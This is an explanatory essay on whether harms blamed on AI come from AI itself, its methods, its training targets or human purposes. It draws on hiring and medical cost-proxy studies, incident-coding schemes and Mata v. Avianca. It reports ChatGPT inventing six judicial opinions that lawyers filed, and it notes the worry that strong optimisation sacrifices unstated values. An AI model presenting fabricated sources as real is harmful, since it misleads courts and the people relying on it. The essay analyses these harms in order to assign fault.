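# Do AI's Faults Lie in AI Itself, in Its Methods, or in the Goals People Give It?

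## What can be at fault when AI is blamed

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose name for computer systems that do work people used to think needed human judgement, such as ranking job applicants or answering questions in plain language. When these systems do harm, critics disagree about whether to blame AI itself, the particular technique the system uses, or the aims of the people who built it, bought it or profited from it. The right repair depends on which of these is at fault. Engineers can replace a technique, but changing an aim takes a manager, a regulator or a court. If the fault lies in AI itself, neither repair will help.

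### One rejection, five possible origins

Suppose a bank uses a program to score every application for its call-centre jobs, and its recruiters read only the top 5%. After a year, the bank discovers that the program screened out hundreds of people who went on to do the same job very well for competitors. Many had a gap of a year or more in their work history, often because they had been caring for a relative.

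The score came from *training*; nobody at the bank wrote a rule about gaps. The builder supplied records of past employees, each marked as a success or a failure, and a procedure adjusted the program's internal numbers to make its scores match those marks as closely as it could. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two algorithms that people treat as one in everyday talk. The "trainer" processes the past records and produces the "screener", which is the finished scoring rule. Applicants deal only with the screener, but people make their choices when they set up the trainer.

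The fault may lie in the *method*, the technique people use to build and train a system, such as a hand-written rule set, a regression (a formula that adds up weighted features) or a neural network. If the bank's builder used a simple regression, a gap lowers every applicant's score by the same number of points, even if the applicant has ten years of call-centre experience. A method that lets features interact could let that experience cancel the penalty.

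The fault may also lie in the *data*. Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, told the US agency that polices job discrimination how examples mislead. Past supervisors may have marked some people down unfairly, in which case the program reproduces their prejudice. The records may also include too few people from some groups to show what makes them good at the job. Records also lack detail. The bank's files, for example, show that there was a gap but not the reason for it.

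The *training objective* is the measurable quantity that training makes as large or as small as possible. "Good employee" is not a measurable quantity, so somebody has to choose one, and the bank's builder chose "still employed after twelve months". That is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of the thing people care about. Carers may leave sooner than others and still be the best people on the phones while they stay. The scores could then predict the twelve-month mark perfectly and the program would go on rejecting good applicants. (Discrimination lawyers often use "proxy" for something else, an innocent-looking feature that stands in for race or sex. Barocas and Selbst give the case of Evolv, a company that found distance from home to work to be one of the best predictors of staff turnover, and dropped it because neighbourhoods are racially segregated.)

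The fault can also lie in the *purpose*, which is what the people who commission or deploy a system want it to achieve. Perhaps the bank wants staff who will never ask for part-time hours and knows that gaps pick out the ones who might. In that case the program does what the bank ordered. Barocas and Selbst thought such hidden intent was much rarer than accidental discrimination, because consciously prejudiced employers gain little from going to such trouble to disguise their prejudice when most discrimination is already hard to prove.

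The fault can also lie in the *incentive* behind the purpose, meaning whatever rewards or penalises people for choosing one purpose, proxy or release date over another. The twelve-month figure is free because it is already in the payroll database, while grading phone calls costs money. The recruitment manager's bonus depends on filling posts quickly. The bank therefore shuts carers out, even though nobody in this version wants to.

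In disputes over AI, the builder and the *deployer*, the organisation that puts a system to use, are often different companies. Workday sells hiring software to thousands of employers. *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit* (Hale, 2026) reports a plaintiff's allegation that this software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before any employer could consider him. *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the company answered applicants in a federal discrimination case that November by calling itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says that two companies built the disputed features on different data, and that each customer switches them on and configures them. The applicants blame the software, and Workday points to the employers who used it. The November filings concern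 only who may sue together, so they don't settle where the fault lies.

### Telling the origins apart

A *controlled comparison* changes either the method or the goal, while keeping the other fixed, to see which change removes the harm. The bank could retrain the same regression on graded phone calls. If the carers' scores recover, the twelve-month target was to blame.

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) compares two methods given the same task, which was to choose for interview the applicants whom a firm would end up hiring. It uses application records from a Fortune 500 firm that was recruiting for consulting, financial analysis and data science. The conventional method, supervised learning, ranks applicants by its best estimate from past records. The alternative ranks them by the most optimistic estimate consistent with the records, so if two applicants have equal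 prospects, it favors the one with less informative records. The interview results are then added to the records.

| Who chooses the interviewees | Share Black or Hispanic | Estimated share the firm would hire |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The firm's recruiters | 9.4% | 10% |
| Supervised learning | 4.2% | 32% |
| The exploring method | 24.3% | 27% |

The hiring figures for the two programs are estimates, because nobody can observe whether the firm would have hired people it never interviewed. Both programs had the same goal, "find people we will hire", but one technique more than halved the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees and the other more than doubled it. This is good evidence that the fault lay in the method, and against any claim that AI screening must narrow the field. Recruiters working without either program were worse than both at finding people the firm would hire.

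A sceptic can object that the two methods have slightly different objectives. Supervised learning is used to select the best hires in this round, while the exploring method also takes into account what the firm will learn for later rounds. On that reading, Li and colleagues changed the training objective as well as the technique.

The objection depends on a convention about what counts as a goal. From here on, *goals* covers both the training objective and the purpose. One could just as well count the training objective as part of the method, since engineers usually choose it, often because it is easy to compute, and the deployer may never learn what it was. Doing so would move many cases from "bad goal" to "bad method" without revealing anything new about them. Where the difference matters, it is safer to name the training objective or the purpose specifically.

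### The thesis and three rivals

The thesis examined here is that the faults people attribute to AI are faults of today's methods or of human goals, not of AI itself.

A single fault that persisted through every change of method and goal would refute the thesis that AI's faults lie in its methods or goals rather than in AI itself. But every AI system has some method and some goal, so a defender could attribute any fault to one or the other and make the thesis impossible to refute. To mean anything, the thesis must also claim that for each fault, people could realistically adopt another method or goal under which a system does the same work without the fault. Data are hard to place in this scheme because the prejudice in the bank's records came from people, but copying old records was part of the method.

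Three other views compete with it.

*The tool is neutral, and only its users are at fault.* A blog post in Communications of the ACM, a computing society's magazine, comes close to this view with the sentence "Learning algorithms are neutral". But the post also blames the limits of algorithms, their bugs and their bad data, and calls "stuff that does not work" the most menacing risk. If a tool doesn't work, the fault is in the tool, unless one blames whoever chose to rely on it.

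*The methods have built-in goals.* A method that learns from the past favors the kinds of people who did well in the past, whatever the deployer wants. In the hiring study, supervised learning selected fewer minority applicants for interviews, even though it was given no instruction about race. On this view, attributing AI's faults to human goals overlooks the goal built into the method.

*Powerful optimisation is dangerous under almost any goal.* Optimisation is the search for whatever scores highest on an objective. Any objective people can write down omits things they care about, and a strong enough search will sacrifice them. Of the three, this comes closest to finding a fault in AI itself, because a new technique or a kinder owner would not remove the danger while the search stays strong.

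### Early statements

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded the study of control in machines and living things, gave the best-known statement of the worry about goals. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) considers machines that act too fast and too irrevocably for anyone to interrupt. Wiener wrote that people who use them need to make certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is what they actually want and not just something similar. In one of his examples, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output bankrupts its owner by making bottles nobody will buy. In another, a machine learns to fight a nuclear war. It would have to learn from war games, because enough real wars to learn from would probably kill everyone. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may destroy the country while winning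 on points.

Read alone, Wiener's sentence supports the thesis that the trouble goes away once people put in the right purpose. The rest of the essay supports it less. Wiener rejected outright the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it, and pointed to draughts programs that could beat their own programmers after 10 to 20 hours of training. He also considered the difference in speed between people and machines one of the main causes of danger. A bottle factory that took ten years to overproduce would not worry anyone. The danger he described requires both a wrong purpose and a fast machine, so he partly agrees with those who fear optimisation itself.

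Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996) sorts bias by its source. *Preexisting* bias comes from society or from the designers' own attitudes, as when a loan program marks down applicants from poor districts. *Technical* bias comes from the tool's limits, as when a booking screen with room for only a few flights favours those ranked first. *Emergent* bias appears after release, when the users or the society change. In the paper's example, the program that matched American medical graduates to hospitals served couples badly once enough women had entered medicine to make couples among the graduates common. Emergent bias is a problem for the thesis because both the method and the goal may have been sound when the system was designed. A defender would have to reply that the goal became outdated and the deployer kept it anyway.

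Kleinberg and colleagues place the fault firmly with people. They argue that society needs safeguards against "the biases of the people who built" algorithms, not against the algorithms themselves. People choose the outcome to predict, the inputs and the training sample, and investigators can examine the record of each choice in a way they can't examine a recruiter's hunch. A gap in hiring between men and women could come from any of those choices, from a rule that uses sex directly, or from inequalities that existed long before anyone applied, and the paper offers a way to apportion the gap among such sources. This depends on builders storing the data and records, and without rules requiring them to, detecting discrimination could become harder than it is now. The argument also covers only discrimination in screening decisions, not every fault of every AI system. Even within hiring, it is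 hard to apply to Li and colleagues' supervised model, which reduced minority interviews without any obvious prejudice on its builders' part.

The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang blamed the economy that rewards AI's builders rather than the builders themselves. In *Interview: Ted Chiang* (2021), Ezra Klein of the New York Times raised the fear that superintelligent AI will kill everyone, and Chiang replied that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism". To support this, he imagined the same technology in a world run on Denmark's principles, with universal health care and perhaps a basic income. He thought people would then fear a new technology much less, because most of the dread concerns companies that use it to cut costs by laying people off. A later essay of his, excerpted in *Ted Chiang on the Risks of AI* (2023), asks how to keep AI from becoming another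 McKinsey, the management consultancy, and serving as "capital's willing executioners".

This claim is about incentives, and it is more modest than the thesis. Chiang spoke of most fears, and he added that not all technology would become benign in his imagined world. He was also explaining fears, which are different from faults. The bank's regression, with its fixed penalty for gaps, would misjudge applicants in Copenhagen too, though the mistake would harm them less. And he set superintelligence aside partly because he expected software to advance slowly, from the level of an amoeba to that of an ant and then a mouse. Language models have not developed in that order.

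### Harm and wrong

"Fault" can mean a defect or a ground for blame, and people arguing about AI switch between the two meanings. Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark (2024) borrow a useful distinction from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg in *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs*. A *harm* is a setback to someone's interests that leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. A *wrong* is unjust treatment of someone, through an act or omission that nobody can morally defend.

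Harm and wrongdoing can each occur without the other. A program that selects an employee for a justified layoff harms that person without wronging anyone. A cancer-screening program that raises a false alarm may do the same, provided the clinic followed the evidence and good practice. Diberardino and colleagues describe a job seeker whom one company's algorithm rejects for belonging to a protected group, but who gladly accepts an offer from a second company. If the applicant never wanted the first job, the first company has wronged them but arguably not harmed them.

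Recruiters at the hypothetical bank open one application in twenty, so nineteen in twenty applicants suffer a setback however good the program is. The number of rejections therefore cannot show whether anyone was wronged. That depends on whether the bank tested the score with reasonable care, or learned that it harmed carers and kept it because it was cheap.

The distinction also limits what the thesis can usefully claim. Diberardino and colleagues note that an earthquake harms people but cannot wrong them, whereas shoddy construction can do both. If AI systems are like earthquakes in this respect, they cannot wrong anyone, but only because a wrong requires someone capable of acting unjustly. We could not infer from this how dangerous the systems are. The thesis is worth testing as a claim about defects and harms, and about whether they would persist under other methods and goals.

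## Reading an incident report for the source of the harm

Most people who have to judge an AI harm never see the system's code or the builder's emails. They have a news story, or an entry in a public database compiled from news stories. One well-documented case illustrates how much they can learn from such a record.

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight to New York. When Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit, Mata's lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to look for precedents. ChatGPT is OpenAI's chatbot, built on a *language model*, a neural network trained first to predict text and then to answer questions and carry out tasks. It gave Schwartz six judicial opinions that did not exist.

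Midpage's summary of the court's ruling, *Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, gives the sequence of events. Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca signed and filed the papers on 1 March 2023 without meaningfully checking them. Two weeks later Avianca replied that it could not find several of the cases. On 25 April LoDuca filed excerpts from the invented opinions. ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K* quotes the judge, Castel, as saying that the lawyers "did not begin to dribble out the truth until May 25". Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 between them (*Mata v. Avianca, Inc*, 2023).

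### What the system was for, and whether it worked

An assessor should start by writing down what the system was for, and for whom. OpenAI built a general chatbot, while the lawyers wanted legal research. Sources also differ on who counts as the "deployer". *Incident 541*, the entry for this case in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI harms, lists OpenAI as the developer and the two lawyers as the deployers. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, counts OpenAI as both developer and deployer of ChatGPT, and the people typing into it as users. "Deployer error" would therefore mean an error by the lawyers under the first convention and by OpenAI under the second.

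The next question is whether the system works at all. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that critics and policymakers keep skipping this question. If a product works, people can weigh its benefits against its costs. If it doesn't, there is little to weigh and it should not be on the market. Consumer-protection law already gives regulators ways to act against such products. For example, auditors of hiring tools check whether a tool selects enough people from protected groups, but rarely check whether it selects people who can do the job.

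"Works" is hard to define, though. Raji and colleagues consider three definitions and find fault with each. The first is that a system is fit for its intended use, but some intended uses are impossible, such as reading criminality from a face. The second is that it lives up to the vendor's claims, but the vendor may have promised too little to solve the problem. The third is that it meets the expectations of everyone affected, which is so broad that it covers all of AI ethics. So they classified failures instead. From a repository of more than 800 cases, they kept 283, dating from 2012 to 2021, in which the technology itself had failed, and sorted them into four groups: impossible tasks, engineering failures, failures after deployment, and false or misleading claims about what a product can do.

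Their list of engineering failures includes choosing the wrong target variable, which is a choice of goal. By this list the hypothetical bank's program didn't work, although by its own twelve-month measure it could work perfectly. It is better to ask separately whether a system met the measure it was trained on and whether it achieved its purpose. If it missed the measure, the method or the data is suspect. If it met the measure but didn't achieve the purpose, the proxy is probably at fault. If it achieved the purpose and people suffered anyway, the assessor should examine the purpose and the incentives behind it.

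ChatGPT wrote fluent, plausible legal prose but failed as a source of case law. Legal research tools that look up real documents before answering also invent material, so the failure wasn't simply due to lawyers using a consumer product. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that reports rates of 17% to 33% for these tools.

In 2022 Raji and colleagues also called fears of over-capable AI "extremely premature", because a system has to work before it can be too capable. That judgement has aged badly, but the case for asking first whether a system works doesn't depend on it.

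### Who intended what

Nobody in the *Mata* case seems to have wanted fake precedents at the outset. Schwartz told the court he had been "unaware that its content could be false". But by the middle of March, Avianca had given the lawyers good reason to check the cases, and they kept defending them. According to Midpage, the court found subjective bad faith, consisting of conscious avoidance and misleading statements. An assessor who has to record a single intent for the whole episode will miss that the lawyers' state of mind changed between 1 March and late April.

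The court in *Mata v. Avianca* wrote that there is "nothing inherently improper about using a reliable artificial intelligence tool", but that the rules give lawyers a "gatekeeping role", which these lawyers abandoned. The court did not decide whether ChatGPT was at fault. It was applying a rule about the duties of attorneys, and OpenAI had filed nothing. Another federal judge, Brantley Starr, responded to the affair by making lawyers certify that their filings were free of AI text or that a human had checked them, according to OECD's *Federal Judge Bans Unverified AI-Generated Legal Filings After ChatGPT Hallucination Incident* (2023). Judges are still dividing blame among the humans. In the Delaware case described in Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*, a magistrate found that three attorneys had broken conduct rules over invented authorities but fined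 only two of them; the third had received the filing at the last minute.

### What the public record cannot show

Most AI incidents leave a much thinner record than a lawsuit, which at least puts people under oath. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) separates two kinds of gap in that record. Some facts exist but are unavailable to outsiders, such as the exact model and its settings. Others can't be recovered because the operator never kept the logs or somebody destroyed them. Compulsory reporting would help only with the first kind.

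We can only partly establish the cause of a harm from an incident report. Saying that an AI system caused a harm means that the harm would not have happened if the system had behaved differently, and nobody can observe what would have happened in that case. We know that the opinions ChatGPT invented in *Mata* would not have existed without it, but we don't know whether Schwartz would have checked them if the chatbot had attached a plain warning to each citation. We can't learn that from press reports, though it matters a great deal for dividing the fault between OpenAI and the lawyers.

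### Goals, methods and failures

Researchers have built schemes for coding incident reports systematically. The one that looks closest to the question here is *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022), which labels each incident with the system's goals, its methods, and the technical causes of the failure.

Coders begin with the goal because they can usually identify it from the report. They mark the relevant passages, choose a goal label, and look up earlier incidents with the same goal. They use the methods recorded for those incidents, along with expert knowledge of such systems, to infer which methods this system probably used. They then search past incidents by method and use the recorded causes of failure to infer the likely causes of this one. They mark every label "known" or "potential" and attach the supporting text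 and their reasons.

For the first 41 incidents, about 12% of the database at the time, the coders recorded on average 1.20 goals, 2.43 methods and 3.78 technical causes. Of these roughly 304 labels, 51.32%, or about 156, were marked only as "potential". If all the goal labels were known, roughly 61% of the labels for methods and causes were informed guesses. Since coders draw on earlier labels when they choose new ones, they can repeat a wrong guess about one translation system when they label the next. The "potential" marks let readers see where this might have happened, and anyone writing an assessment could usefully mark claims about purposes and incentives in the same way.

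The larger difficulty is that the scheme uses "goals" to mean functions, such as "Translation" or "Face Recognition". The bank's program would get the same goal label whether the bank wanted the best people on the phones or staff who would never ask for part-time hours. The scheme also defines all causes as technical. A coder therefore cannot record that the purpose was bad, or that the deployer chose a proxy because it was free. Counting these labels to conclude that AI's faults are technical would be circular.

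Pittaras and McGregor describe the scheme as early work by machine-learning engineers, and they planned to add other perspectives. Paeth and colleagues, including both of them, acknowledge that the scheme fits poorly when AI does harm without any technical failing, as with malicious deepfakes (fabricated images, audio or video of real people). They suggest leaving such incidents uncoded, which is sensible but excludes from the count many of the cases in which the goal was most clearly to blame.

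The entry for *Mata* has no labels from this scheme. From the labels listed in AI Incident Database's *GMF*, a coder would probably choose "Chatbot" as the goal, "Transformer" (the type of neural network behind ChatGPT) as the technology, and "Misinformation Generation Hazard" as the failure, none of which mentions the lawyers.

### Six mechanisms of harm

Hoffmann works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, and sorts incidents by how the harm came about. Three of the six mechanisms are intentional:

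- *harm by design*, where the developer built the system to do harm, as with apps that make fake nude pictures of real people
- *misuse*, where a user turns a system to harm against the developer's intentions
- *attacks* on AI systems

The other three are unintentional:

- *AI failures*, meaning errors, malfunctions, declining performance or biased output
- *failures of human oversight*, where the person supervising the system doesn't catch its mistakes
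- *integration harm*, where a system does its job but does damage in the setting where someone has put it

Hoffmann derived the mechanisms from more than 200 incidents that CSET had already studied, then checked them on 200 more chosen at random from the AI Incident Database. An incident could have several mechanisms. AI failure was involved in 89 incidents. In another 48, Hoffmann could not tell whether somebody had built a harmful system or misused an ordinary one, because outsiders rarely know which model a system uses.

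By convention, biased output always counts as AI failure, whatever caused the bias, and this affects what readers can conclude from the 89. Hoffmann's leading example is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white ones. This would count as AI failure whether the formula was poor, the records were skewed, or somebody had chosen the wrong outcome to predict. The bank's program would also count as AI failure, although only its target was wrong.

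The other convention is to presume that harm was unintended unless there is evidence to the contrary. Hoffmann acknowledges that intent is a spectrum that includes negligence and reckless disregard, and that judging it would require access to how companies make decisions. The presumption is fair to the accused, but it also contributes to the finding that most incidents are unintentional. "Unintended" is also a broad category. Starbucks's scheduling software, which saved the company money and gave staff erratic hours, is classified as integration harm because the company probably did not set out to cause hardship. In the terms used here, the purpose and the incentive could still be at fault.

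By Hoffmann's definitions, *Mata* would be an AI failure and a failure of human oversight, but not misuse, which requires a user who means harm. Other sources use the word more loosely. *Chicago Housing Authority Lawyers Cite Fake AI-Generated Case in Court Filing* (2025), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, applies "misuse" to a very similar filing and points to the law firm's failure to verify. Adding up "misuse" cases across databases would therefore combine intentional harm with carelessness.

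### Coding the nearest cause

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, coded 499 incidents involving systems that produce text, images, audio or video. (Megan Li is not the Li of the hiring study.) Two coders trained together on a tenth of the incidents, coded the rest separately, and resolved every disagreement through discussion. They could assign more than one failure to an incident, so the failure counts add up to more than 499.

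| Stage at which the failure arose | Incidents | Most common failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use | 301 | Malicious use (198) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | Hallucination, meaning false claims presented as fact (56) |
| Design | 112 | Problems with collecting and using data (86) |
| Release | 9 | Unanticipated use (6) |

Li and colleagues assign much of the blame to users. In the 198 malicious cases this is mostly fair, since these are largely deepfakes made for fraud, pornography or political deception. But Li and colleagues coded the issue that "most proximally contributed" to the harm, and the user is nearly always the last person to act before the harm occurs. A company's decision to release a product early, or to advertise it for work it does badly, comes earlier, and journalists seldom see it being made. That may be one reason why only nine incidents are coded as having a release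 failure. Li and colleagues mention a Canadian lawyer who cited invented cases and said she hadn't known that ChatGPT could make things up. They use her case to argue for educating the public, but it could equally be evidence that the maker had not explained the product's limits, which would count as a release failure under their scheme.

When a report did not establish actual harm, the coders also assumed the worst case. For example, a chatbot persuaded one user to have a dog put down, and they coded the incident as though the decision had been wrong. This rule is reasonable for ranking risks but less suitable for deciding fault, because assuming harm also makes the conduct that led to it look worse.

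This scheme, however, gives the most careful answer of the three for invented citations in court. Li and colleagues assign both "Hallucination" and "Improper use", the second because a professional failed to review the output. They add that "both failure modes were necessary" for the harm. The judge would not have received a brief with invented cases if the model had produced real ones or the lawyers had looked them up.

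### One filing, five verdicts

| Who or what classified the *Mata* filing | Classification | Where the fault falls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goals, methods and failures (probable coding) | Chatbot; Transformer; Misinformation Generation Hazard | The technology |
| CSET's mechanisms (probable coding) | AI failure; failure of human oversight | The model and the lawyers |
| Li and colleagues (their coding of such cases) | Hallucination; Improper use | The model and the lawyers, jointly |
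| Software that labels the database entry | Cause: AI; unintentional; post-deployment | AI |
| The court | Bad faith; neglect of the gatekeeping role | The lawyers and their firm |

The classifications are largely consistent on the facts but cover different things: what broke, how the harm came about, which failures were closest to it, or who breached a duty to the court. The software's label, "AI," comes from a risk classification developed at MIT and records which party the reports present as the main cause, although the judge punished only people. None of the five covers what OpenAI trained the model to do, so they can't be used to distinguish a fault in the technique from a fault in the training objective.

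### Why the totals don't settle the argument

A reader could blame the technology by citing Hoffmann's 89 incidents out of 200 (about 45%), or blame people by citing Li and colleagues' 301 out of 499 (about 60%). Both figures are accurate, and they don't contradict each other, because Hoffmann's sample covers AI of every kind and Li and colleagues' covers only generative systems. Velázquez and colleagues analyzed 639 incidents involving a wide range of AI and found that most harms were not malicious and fell on the person using the system. Li and colleagues contrast their own results with these and attribute the contrast to the difference between generative and older AI.

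People can also put the same facts into different categories. After a cheating scandal in British visa tests, the testing company ETS ran voice-recognition software over the recordings and classed 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid and 39% as questionable. The government cancelled visas based on these results. Raji and colleagues file the case under faulty design, because the system was designed to put catching cheats ahead of protecting the innocent. Hoffmann files it under failed human oversight, because two members of staff had to agree before the company declared a test invalid. Both classifications are defensible, but they differ on whether engineers or reviewers need to fix the problem. Clearer instructions would reduce such differences but not remove them. Paeth and colleagues report that annotators still disagreed after repeated rounds of new definitions and examples.

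All three schemes also depend on what journalists chose to cover. Journalists like deepfakes and scandals. Companies have little reason to publicise what goes wrong during development, and workers who use AI against the rules hide it. Slow harms, such as a gradual loss of skill, never get recorded as incidents. Press coverage also affects who gets blamed. The *Mata* entry gathers 58 press reports. Most of the headlines describe the lawyer's actions, such as using, citing, apologising or regretting, and one is an appeal to stop blaming ChatGPT. A coder looking for the nearest cause in these reports will therefore identify the lawyer.

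Court records are a useful check because judges have to deal with false citations whether or not they are newsworthy. Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a list of decisions about AI-invented material. It held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 12 October 2026 it held 2,184, of which 1,492 were American, according to Vaquill (2026). The rise may come from wider use of chatbots or from judges who now know what to look for, and the list omits invented cases that nobody noticed.

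Willison (2025) quotes an analysis of the list by Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, who found that people representing themselves account for most of the American cases. Pfefferkorn's explanation is that most Americans can't afford a lawyer, so they turn to free or cheap AI tools. These litigants often lack the training to catch a false citation, so "improper use" is a harsh description of what they did. The price of a lawyer is an incentive in the sense used here, and none of the three schemes has a label for it.

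## Measuring how much of a disparity comes from the chosen target

Incident reports rarely state what a system's builders trained it to do, but investigators who can run the program and inspect its training data can measure how much each of the builders' choices added to the gap between two groups. Kleinberg and colleagues give a formula for this in the appendix to their paper on discrimination. It divides the difference between two groups' average scores into the difference that existed before anyone built the system and the amounts added by the chosen outcome, the inputs and the training.

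### The trainer, the screener and the gap

The formula links the scores from the screener (the finished scoring rule) to the choices people made when they set up the trainer that produced the screener. An investigator can't tell from a screener's code whom it will reject, but can rerun it with one feature of an application changed.

| Symbol | Meaning | At the hypothetical bank |
| --- | --- | --- |
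| x | The complete description of a person | Full work history, including the reason for any gap |
| f(x) | The true value of what the organisation cares about | How good the person would be on the phones |
| g(x) | The outcome the builders chose in its place | Whether the person would stay twelve months |
| r(x) | The part of x that the program receives | The application, which shows a gap but no reason |
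| h | The ideal rule for estimating g from r(x) alone | The rule the builders would find with unlimited records |
| t | The rule that training actually produces | The regression fitted to the bank's own files |

Kleinberg and colleagues define h loosely. A natural reading is that h gives the average of g among all people who look identical in r. The notation t∘r means "reduce the description to r, then apply t".

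Now take an advantaged and a disadvantaged group. A fraction p(x) of the advantaged group fits the description x, and so does a fraction q(x) of the disadvantaged group. For any quantity v, D(v) is the advantaged group's average minus the disadvantaged group's average:

D(v) = Σ [p(x) − q(x)] v(x), summed over every possible x

The gap in the scores people receive is D(t∘r). To derive the formula, add and subtract the gaps in h∘r, g and f. This leaves the total unchanged, because each added quantity cancels, and the pieces then fall into four groups:

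D(t∘r) = D(f) + [D(g) − D(f)] + [D(h∘r) − D(g)] + [D(t∘r) − D(h∘r)]

- D(f) is the existing gap, which Kleinberg and colleagues call structural disadvantage. If one group went to worse schools, its members may do worse at college on average, whatever rule the college uses to admit them.
- D(g) − D(f) is the target term, the amount added by predicting g instead of f.
- D(h∘r) − D(g) is the input term, the amount added by working from a partial description.
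- D(t∘r) − D(h∘r) is the training term, the amount added because builders have to estimate the rule from the records they have.

Because D uses only averages, D(g) − D(f) equals D(g − f). So the target term is the proxy's average error in one group minus its average error in the other. A proxy that understates everyone's need by the same amount adds nothing to the gap.

The input term can be counterintuitive, because removing race from the inputs may widen a racial gap. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of teachers whose racial bias affects their recommendation letters. Only a program that receives applicants' race can detect that one group earns better college grades than would be expected from its letters, and correct for it. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* reports a medical case in which family history was recorded less completely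 for some racial groups than for others. When race was removed from the inputs, Black participants' share of the half with the highest predicted risk fell from 74.4% to 66.1%, and the program underestimated their risk.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. A clinic scores its patients from 0 to 100 and offers a nurse's help to those with the highest scores. Group A has always had good access to doctors, and group B has not. The builders use medical cost as a proxy for need.

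| Stage | Group A average | Group B average | Gap (A minus B) | Change in the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True need | 40 | 50 | −10 | |
| Cost, put on the same scale | 46 | 44 | +2 | +12 (target) |
| Best estimate of cost from the inputs | 45.5 | 44.5 | +1 | −1 (inputs) |
| Score after training | 47 | 44 | +3 | +2 (training) |

The gap starts at −10 because group B is sicker, so accurate scores would put B ahead by 10 points. (In hiring, where f measures how well people would do the job, existing disadvantage normally makes D(f) positive.) The final scores put A ahead by 3, a shift of 13 points away from need. The target adds 12 points, training adds 2, and the inputs subtract 1. An auditor who looked only at the final 3-point gap might think the problem minor.

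The right repair depends on how much each source contributes to the gap. If the clinic bought enough data to remove the training error completely, the gap would fall from +3 to +1, and the healthier group would still come out ahead.

### The hospital program that predicted cost

The best-documented real case resembles the clinic. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial program that American health systems use to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The paper doesn't name the program's maker, but KFF Health News' *Racial Bias In Hospitals* (2019) identifies it as Optum. By industry estimates, programs of this type score about 200 million Americans a year.

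Obermeyer and colleagues had the program's inputs, its training objective and the patients' later health records, whereas most outside researchers see only what such a program produces. Their sample included 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The program used a year of insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict each patient's total medical cost for the following year. The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of predicted cost and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

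The researchers compared the health of Black and White patients with equal scores. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, about 26% more than the 3.8 among White patients. Laboratory results and blood-pressure readings also showed more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia among Black patients than among White patients with the same scores. These measurements are important because, unlike a count of diagnosed conditions, they don't depend on doctors having made the diagnoses.

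The usual check, comparing patients' scores with their later costs, would not have revealed the problem. The score was fair as a prediction of cost, since patients with equal scores went on to cost roughly the same. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including transport and work commitments that keep poorer patients from seeking care, distrust of the health system, and doctors' attitudes. They conclude that an accurate prediction of cost is bound to be racially biased as a prediction of health. If so, a better technique for predicting cost would not have helped.

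The overall averages would have misled an auditor too. Black patients in the sample had about 58% more active illnesses than White patients (1.90 against 1.20), but their care cost only 12% more ($8,442 against $7,540). The program ranked Black patients as slightly needier on average, at the 52nd percentile against the 50th, but this difference was far too small. Cost concealed most of the gap in need here, rather than reversing it as in the invented clinic.

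To estimate how the disparity affected access, the researchers simulated a world without it. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients automatically put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%. No program could be expected to reach the 46.5% that news reports often quote, because the simulation used illnesses recorded in the year the score was supposed to predict, which nobody could have known in advance.

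The retraining experiment is more useful for assigning fault. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models with the same method, patients and inputs, again excluding race, and changed only the target. They then looked at patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

| Target | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the top group |
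| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

This is a controlled comparison because it changes the goal and keeps the method fixed. With illness as the target, the Black share of the top group nearly doubled, but the group accounted for less of the spending, 12.1% instead of 16.5%.

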